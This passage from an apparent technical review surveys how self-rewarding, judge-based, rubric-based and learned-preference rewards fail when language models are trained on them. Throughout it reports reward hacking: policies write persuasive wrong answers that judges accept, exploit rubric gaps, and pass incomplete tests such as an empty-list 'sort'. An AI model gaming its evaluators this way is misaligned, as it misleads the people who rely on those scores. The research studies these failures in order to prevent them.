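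Better training settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the run still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward, to test whether a self-reward corrects mistakes or only reinforces them. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer. This extends support for the sharpening account beyond majority voting, the only reward the theorem covers. He and colleagues give a proof sketch for most confidence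 rewards, but self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

When He and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were almost always wrong, its accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved. The model can hardly have learned better mathematics from those labels, so part of the early gain must have another source. Perhaps training makes the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever its most likely answer is already correct. A rise in test scores during the first few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that the self-reward favours correct answers.

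### Why the number of problems matters

The run on the same 32 problems also fits a wider pattern, in which models trained on small sets do not collapse. He and colleagues gave every run 600 steps and varied only the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result. Less training does not explain the stability, because a model trained on 32 problems works through them 600 times. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises isolated answers without changing its general behaviour, and the KL divergence in the 32-problem run reached only 0.057.

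Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical account of the threshold. Take N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds that the model answers A on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone and v is a tendency that all the problems share, such as a habit of writing a particular number. The strength of the shared tendency is λ. If p is the probability of answering A, a vote among three samples pushes the log-odds on average by

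F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when A is ahead and negative when B is ahead. Training with step size η then moves each problem at the rate

(η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. The first term is the sharpening that He and colleagues describe. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem receives a smaller part of the training. The second term does not shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared tendency.

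Suppose half the problems favour A by 60 to 40 and half favour B by the same margin. The pushes cancel, and the shared tendency doesn't change. If chance then tilts every problem slightly towards A, so that the first group stands at 62% for A and the second at 42%, the push towards A in the first group becomes stronger than the push towards B in the second. The average push is about +0.009, and the tilt grows. If the groups had started at 90 to 10, a similar tilt would have produced an average push of about −0.005 and died away. Problems amplify a shared bias when the model's preferred answer has a probability below 79%, and suppress it above that.

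Collapse is therefore a race. Each problem has to settle on its own answer before the common bias overwhelms it, and with more problems each one settles more slowly. Ding estimates the critical number as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial chance tilt and G is larger for models that start out less confident. Doubling the strength of the shared tendency cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter.

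Simulations of the model reproduced the threshold. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory does not yet give a usable safety limit. Forecasts from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often collapse would occur. Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers within a batch. It stopped the drift to one uniform answer in the simplified model, but the Transformer settled into another collective pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered. Checking only for identical answers could miss this failure.

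### Confident mistakes and a remedy without labels

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measure the fault in the reward itself. They compare the reward r that each answer received with the reward r\* that a true answer key would have given:

noise = average of |r − r\*|

A majority-vote reward has no noise when the majority is right, however large the majority. When 60% of the samples share a mistake and 20% are right, the noise is 0.80, because the 60% are wrongly rewarded and the 20% are wrongly denied a reward. If training raises the share with that mistake to 90% and leaves 5% right, the noise rises to 0.95, so the reward becomes less accurate as the model grows more confident in its mistake.

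Two other measures of the error track how closely the reward follows the policy's own verdict, and whether errors more often reward wrong answers or withhold reward from right ones. Tan and colleagues separated the effects by corrupting true rewards on arithmetic problems in controlled ways. More noise lowered the final accuracy and, past some point, made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. As training went on, the errors in ordinary self-rewards shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

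Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two models at once. Both answer each problem, and their pooled answers set the reward. When the answers agree strongly, the reward stays close to a plain vote. When they are divided, minority answers receive partial credit and the method trains on fewer copies of the leading answer. Each model learns from a different part of the data, which keeps their mistakes from converging too quickly. A final step merges the two models into one.

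The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged over six sets of problems. The last column gives the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Training | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Reward equal to the answer's share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
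| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Votes that also cover rephrased questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

On single attempts, RLER achieved about 89% of the improvement that came from training with true answers (11.8 of 13.2 points), which is substantial for a method that uses no labels. However, every self-rewarded model found a right answer within eight attempts less often than the untrained model did (last column). Sharpening should have this effect, because the model stops giving its minority answers, some of which were correct.

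RLER weakens the link between a model's confidence and its reward, but the pooled verdict still comes from the models in training. If those models make the same mistake, the pooled verdict repeats it. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose another label-free remedy, in which one model answers normally and then answers again after temporarily unlearning its dominant responses. They report better accuracy than majority voting across eight benchmarks and steadier training. Both remedies look for disagreement that a majority vote would hide, but neither can detect a mistake on which the answers still agree.

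### What a few true answers can do

A small set of labelled problems can preserve the early gains by showing when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, roughly 170 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the stopping point chosen on the small set was close to the best one for the others. The labels served as an audit set for the stopping rule and never entered the reward. A collapse this large is visible without the finer statistics otherwise needed to decide how large a human check must be.

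The self-reward alone cannot show whether a run is collapsing, because it approaches its maximum in a collapsing run but also did so in the healthy run on 32 problems. He et al. propose using the moment of collapse to forecast how much a model would gain from training on true answers. The forecast takes little compute and did well across seven models. They list it as needing no labels, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-rewards are accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires true answers.

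Early stopping only preserves the best model reached so far. Shafayat and colleagues tried two ways of making the training run itself safer. First, they froze the original model's majority votes and trained against those fixed labels. Training became stable, with accuracy comparable to that of training on live votes. This resembles the counterfactual repair of Armstrong and colleagues, since the policy can no longer change the labels it is scored against. It also has the same limit, because the original model's mistakes stay in the labels permanently.

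Second, they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse over three passes, and it reached a level comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. They could select the easy problems without labels, by how lopsided the first vote was. They caution that longer training could still cause a collapse. The recipe also leaves out the harder problems that a stronger model would need to learn from.

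Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong labels cause the damage. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and, in a second set of runs, used the true answers to discard every wrong vote, which stabilised training. In the runs that kept the wrong votes, the votes became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, as one would expect if errors reinforce themselves.

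A real project cannot discard wrong votes without knowing which ones are wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore obtained true answers for 20% of the samples during training. Choosing those samples at random did not prevent collapse. Their own method chooses samples where it predicts a correction would change the update most, and drops other votes that look unreliable. It improved on majority voting across several models. *TraPO* (2025) reports performance close to full supervision with labels for only 10% of the data, using the labelled problems to decide which self-rewards to trust on the rest. This is compatible with the failure of random selection, because a few true answers correct only a few of the bad votes directly but can do much more if they help to filter the rest.

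### Compilers and proof checkers

Software can also provide an outside signal. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, rejects invalid code however confident the model was in it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If all 32 samples contain the same invalid step, Lean rejects them all, even though a majority vote would reward them.

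He and colleagues argue for such rewards on the grounds that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need weeks or years to find a proof that Lean can verify in seconds. Some integrals are hard to solve, but a computer can test a proposed solution by evaluating it at several points. These checks stay equally strict as the model becomes more capable, and their results don't depend on which answer the model is most likely to give, so they count as external calibration when they set the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds some of this evidence to majority voting by giving more weight to answers that a tool has verified.

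These checks stay independent only while the policy cannot tamper with them, and people still decide what they check. Suppose a team wants code that sorts lists of numbers, and its only test is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The compiler and the test both work correctly, but the team's description of sorting is incomplete. A second test, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, fixes this. The team must still choose which inputs to try, how long the program may run and whether to reward readable code.

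Formal mathematics has the same weak point, though it is less obvious. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to translate the original question into that statement. If a translation of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. The risk remains when software does the translating. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that He and colleagues cite, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, too many for people to inspect more than a sample.

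Numerical checks depend on similar choices. A test of an integral that uses only positive numbers cannot distinguish x from its absolute value, |x|, so it accepts an answer that is wrong for every negative number. The person who chose the test points made that mistake possible before training began, and more computation on the same points will not reveal it. Essays and advice cannot be checked at test points, so developers who want an automatic reward usually have a language model judge them.

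## Experiments: a model as judge of its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model in training as its own judge. The model answers prompts, grades its answers, trains on the ones it preferred, and repeats. Yuan, Pang and colleagues wanted to avoid two limits of the InstructGPT method: the limited supply of human preference data, and a reward model that stays fixed while the policy improves.

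### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, selected because their grades matched human rankings. The resulting model, model 1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, then made the higher-graded answer more likely and the lower-graded one less likely. Two rounds of this produced models 2 and 3.

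| Measure | Human-written answers only | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of an answer | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The new finding was that the model became better at grading answers as well as writing them. But the human-ranked examples improved its grading by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-reward by only 3.0. The answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length rather than quality. Yuan and colleagues themselves also preferred the later models in a small blind test on 50 prompts. They leave open whether reward hacking can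 occur in their loop.

Human rankings also revealed a difference between grading prompts that nothing inside the loop would have shown. Before the model had practised grading, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs under the chosen prompt and on 26.6% under another prompt that also used a five-point scale.

### When the judge changes with the policy

In this design, the same weights write and grade the answers, so every update to the writer also changes the grader. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this design on Llama-3.1-8B with safety prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the reference for both answers and verdicts. At the start, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-reward raised its answers' GPT-5 score from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then flipped some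 of the correct verdicts. When this lowered agreement to 80.6%, the gain shrank to 0.3 points, and at 72.1% the score fell by 13.3 points.

A comparison run froze the judge at its starting weights. Both runs shared the first update. After that, at 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 points with the frozen one. At 17.0% agreement, it fell by 48.8 and 6.0 points respectively. Most of the later loss therefore came from feedback between the two roles, as bad verdicts made the judge worse and the worse judge gave more bad verdicts.

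A frozen judge, like frozen majority votes, keeps its original mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues focused the training of Qwen2.5-7B on questions where the judge and the reference disagreed most, quality under a frozen judge fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in one round and hardly recovered. Their method, which weakens the part of each update that would shift the judge's verdicts, ended at 81.7%, also below where it started.

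The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse without any sabotage. Its initial agreement was 71.8%, and ordinary self-rewarding training lowered its quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. The level of agreement at which training becomes harmful varies with the model and the task, so a developer has to measure it each time against judgements from outside the loop.

### Principles and rubrics

A third arrangement gives the judge written standards. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model uses the same fixed principles for every task to criticise and revise responses. Its feedback is used to train a separate reward model, which stays fixed while the policy is trained against it. People write the principles, and the AI's comparisons replace human ratings of which response is less harmful.

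More recent work gives every prompt its own rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Consider a medical question with one criterion of each kind, where the pitfall is recommending a dangerous dose. A response that meets everything else but recommends the dose earns 2.0 of 2.9 points, or 0.69. A safe response that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall earns 1.9, or 0.66. The dangerous response wins without any error by the judge.

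The rubric's author is often a model too. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They compared several sources of reward on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
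| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge evidently helps, and it can come from a good answer as well as from a rubric. Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes systems that use rubrics to distinguish correct answers with sound reasoning from those with poor reasoning.

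In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against rubrics on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers but had no part in the reward. Under the weak judge, the medical policy kept gaining credit for new criteria, and the share of this new credit that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge typically gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted text on roughly the right topic.

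Using a strong judge did not make up for the rubrics' flaws. The three outside models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking truth or forbidding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this imbalance is a likely but unproven cause of the results, and they trained each configuration only once.

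People who write or approve a rubric calibrate the standard but not how the judge applies it, because nobody compares the judge's verdicts with a person's on the answers the policy now writes. They also don't learn what the rubric omits. In this experiment, the judge's errors in applying the rubric and the gaps in the rubric appeared only when graders that played no part in the reward read the outputs. Those graders were also models, but their agreement with medical and scientific experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another.

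*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel over many updates, but a bias rewards the same fault every time, so the model learns to produce it. As one remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, and removing 30% to 50% worked best. This makes individual criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training starts, so it does not address faults that emerge only later in the run.

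### A hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests the self-judging loop on problems with known answers. The judge sees a question and a proposed answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. A separate program compares the final answer with the true one. This comparison, the "hidden anchor", never appears in a prompt or affects the reward. It serves as an audit set for measuring how much the judge overrates the answers.

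The policy and judge were both Qwen3-4B. In each round, the model gave four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, judged them, and was trained with DPO to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems. The judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Three runs gave nearly the same result. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so DPO itself did not cause the widening.

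Training barely changed the number of wrong answers the policy gave, but it made them more persuasive. On a sample of 128 problems, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. A frozen judge would also have accepted most of them. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter than before, so a penalty on length would not have caught them.

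If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, the pass rate is

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, which gives 0.716. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

The bound holds because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Zhou's practical version uses the accuracy before training, because there is evidence that self-judged training hardly changes it. The interesting question is how close the policy comes to the bound.

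| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variant of GSM8K, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The main result depends on an artificial handicap. Zhou made the policy answer in a rigid format with its reasoning switched off, to keep its accuracy low on an easy task. With reasoning on, the same model made so few mistakes that its judge had little chance to err.

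Evidence from programming suggests that a model can overrate its own answers even without the handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote programs that passed hidden tests about 30% of the time, and before any training its own verdicts put the pass rate 27.5 percentage points too high. Selecting the program the judge rated highest out of 16, rather than one at random, widened the gap between judged and actual pass rates from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The full loop gave less predictable results with another policy, Google's Gemma-3-12B, where the judge's pass rate inflated in three runs out of five.

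### Self-preference and panels of judges

One obvious concern is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one standard set of prompts, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores whether changes to response style and training data can reduce self-preference.

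These figures matter most when a judge compares answers from different models. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model wrote every candidate, so an equal bonus for all of them does not change their ranking. Self-preference can still distort training if the judge gives a larger bonus to the answers most typical of its own style. It is also easy to confuse with inability, because a model that cannot detect an error in its own answer may accept the same error from anyone.

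Zhou's results point towards an inability to recognise wrong answers. Judges from other model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, also accepted more of the Qwen policy's wrong answers after training than before. Even when an answer passed only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it, 55% of the wrong answers passed in the run that Zhou reports in most detail, and 65% on average over three runs.

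If the three judges made errors independently, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three would be the product of their individual acceptance rates. Before training, the judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers, so an independent panel would have passed about 24%. The actual panel passed 44%. After training, an independent panel would have passed 47%, while the actual panel passed 55%. By then each judge had become so easy to fool that the panel would have been poor even if the errors had been independent.

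Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If the judges erred independently, a panel that passes an answer only when all three accept it would pass 12.5% of wrong answers. This panel passes 36.5%, almost all of them plausible. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, it passes 73%. Adding more judges of the same kind lowers that figure slowly, and it rewards the policy for writing errors that every judge accepts.

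Zhou also used such a panel as the reward, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge with no role in training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that polling one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.

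### Making the judge answer first

Changing the judge's procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers far more than adding judges did. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719. When the prompt instead required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, the rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the proposed answer.

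A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked as a judge, which puts the limit near 0.07. The observed rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the proposed answer had influenced the judge's supposed recomputation.

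Zhou then made the method stricter by hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem, and used the verdicts as the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflated rewards, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics did not improve.

Much of this success came from handicapping the policy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved only 20%. A model judging its own answers at the real limit of its ability has no such advantage. In the programming test, answering first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that software can match, which essays and advice don't have. Like RLER's pooled verdicts,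 it cannot catch a mistake that the policy and judge share.

### A guarantee of confidence

Fu and colleagues offer a much more favourable account of self-reward, with theorems. Their reward is the model's log-probability for its own response, with no judge's verdict involved. Write y\*_T(x) for the answer that the model finds most likely after T rounds of training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main theorem says that

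P[π_T(y\*_T(x) | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. The number of samples per round is n, and κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty: if its favourite answer has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. The last term shrinks exponentially with more rounds. The theorem also requires a regularisation setting no larger than about 1/√n, and three further conditions:

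- The set of models that training can reach includes the best one for the objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has a probability of at least c.
- That answer always leads its nearest rival by a log-probability margin of at least γ.

The guarantee can be weak for long answers. In the earlier example of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each, c is about 0.00003. With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, and ignoring the omitted factors, the bound guarantees nothing until n reaches about 15 million.

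The formula does not include correctness. Fu and colleagues call y\* the "optimal" response, but they define it as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 meets the guarantee once he writes 54 every time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds align the model with itself rather than with an external preference.

The theorem and Zhou's experiment therefore do not conflict, since they concern different rewards and the theorem is about confidence while the experiment measures correctness. The vanishing term in the theorem is the effect of the starting model's uncertainty. The model's mistaken preferences can remain, as they do in the sharpening theorem of He and colleagues, so Fu and colleagues' interpretation of the vanishing term as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases is open to dispute. A guarantee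 of correctness would need the further assumption that a model's most likely answers are usually right, and testing that assumption requires an answer key or a judge from outside the loop.

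## Experiments: learned models of human preference, with and without fresh labels

Human judgements come from outside the loop, but a reward model fitted to them can go out of date. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), five years before InstructGPT, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on such a model and tested what happens when people stop providing new judgements.

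### Comparing short clips

The agents learned to move simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the true score. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and was trained to maximise the reward that the reward model currently predicted. Software took pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model kept training on the growing set of comparisons, so its training data included new kinds of behaviour soon after the policy learned them.

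Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

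With 700 comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed. With human comparisons, the agent did better than one trained on the true score in Enduro, a racing game, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The method's main appeal was that it could train agents on tasks with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

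In one variant, Christiano and colleagues gathered every comparison at the start of training. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error cannot explain this result, because the labels came from the true score. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy moves away from the behaviour in the early clips, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. The early clips probably contain many missed balls and few winning shots. The researchers conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

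### A gold model in place of people

Tracking how far a policy has drifted from people's wishes would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores and used them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with both models. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call *overoptimisation*.

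They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The researchers fitted α and β to the results separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes an unreliable guide.

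With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.8 at d = 1 and a peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. The gain falls back to 0.8 by d = 4 and to zero at d = 5, where the optimised policy is no better than the original. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per answer, while reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

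The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that it still held. They also tried several ways to delay the decline:

- A KL penalty made training settle earlier but gave no better gold score at a given distance, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.
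- Extra labels helped only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance.
- Four passes over the same labels gave no improvement over one, while four times as many labels gave a substantial one.

The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results too.

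If all the labels describe the starting policy's outputs, adding more brings slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and moving further cannot raise the ceiling. A million comparisons extend that only to 9.9.

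Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Their theory assumes that pairs are chosen for labelling without information about the answers' quality. They leave adaptive collection and human labels to future work.

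### What a simulated human leaves out

A gold model defines the truth in these experiments, so its labels cannot be wrong. Human raters can choose an answer that only looks right, as they did when a simulated robot hand appeared to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and intentions the main limitation of their work. A policy could earn a perfect gold score while exploiting that gap, and the curves would not show it because they measure only how a reward model departs from its labels.

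Reward models may also be more similar to one another than to people. If the gold model and the proxy both score confident prose too highly, a policy that exploits this will raise both scores, and the experiment will show an improvement. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested for overoptimisation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This test detects errors peculiar to one half of the data,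 but it misses mistakes that raters made in both halves.

### Labels on what the policy writes now

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is answer length. Suppose that people value an answer of x hundred words at 6x − x². The value is 5 at 100 words, 8 at 200 and 9 at 300, but it falls to 5 at 500 and 0 at 600. The starting policy writes between 100 and 200 words, so people prefer the longer answer in every comparison. A reward model that can only score length along a straight line learns that longer is better. The policy then learns to write 600-word answers, which get the reward model's highest score even though people value them at 0.

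A small batch of comparisons between 500-word and 600-word answers would expose the mistake, which another million comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers would only confirm. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that if a reward model cannot represent people's judgements exactly, even unlimited labels on old outputs may not lead to the best policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the compatible result that labels on outputs closer to the policy's own can reduce the mismatch, but it gives no rule for how many to collect.

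The old labels remain useful. If the team in the example discarded them and trained only on the new batch, the straight-line model would learn that shorter is always better, and the next policy would write too little. A reward model that can represent a curve needs both batches to find the peak at 300 words.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing labels. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

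R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one stage gives a gain of 5.4 and four give 8.2. The formula multiplies the gain from a single stage of length d/k by k, which is right only if the fourth batch of labels adds as much as the first. The researchers say the formula can hold only up to some number of stages. Refreshing the labels also leaves α unchanged. If labels contain random errors, some of the optimisation goes into selecting answers whose scores those errors raised, and new labels with the same error rate do not stop this.

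### Fresh and stale labels compared

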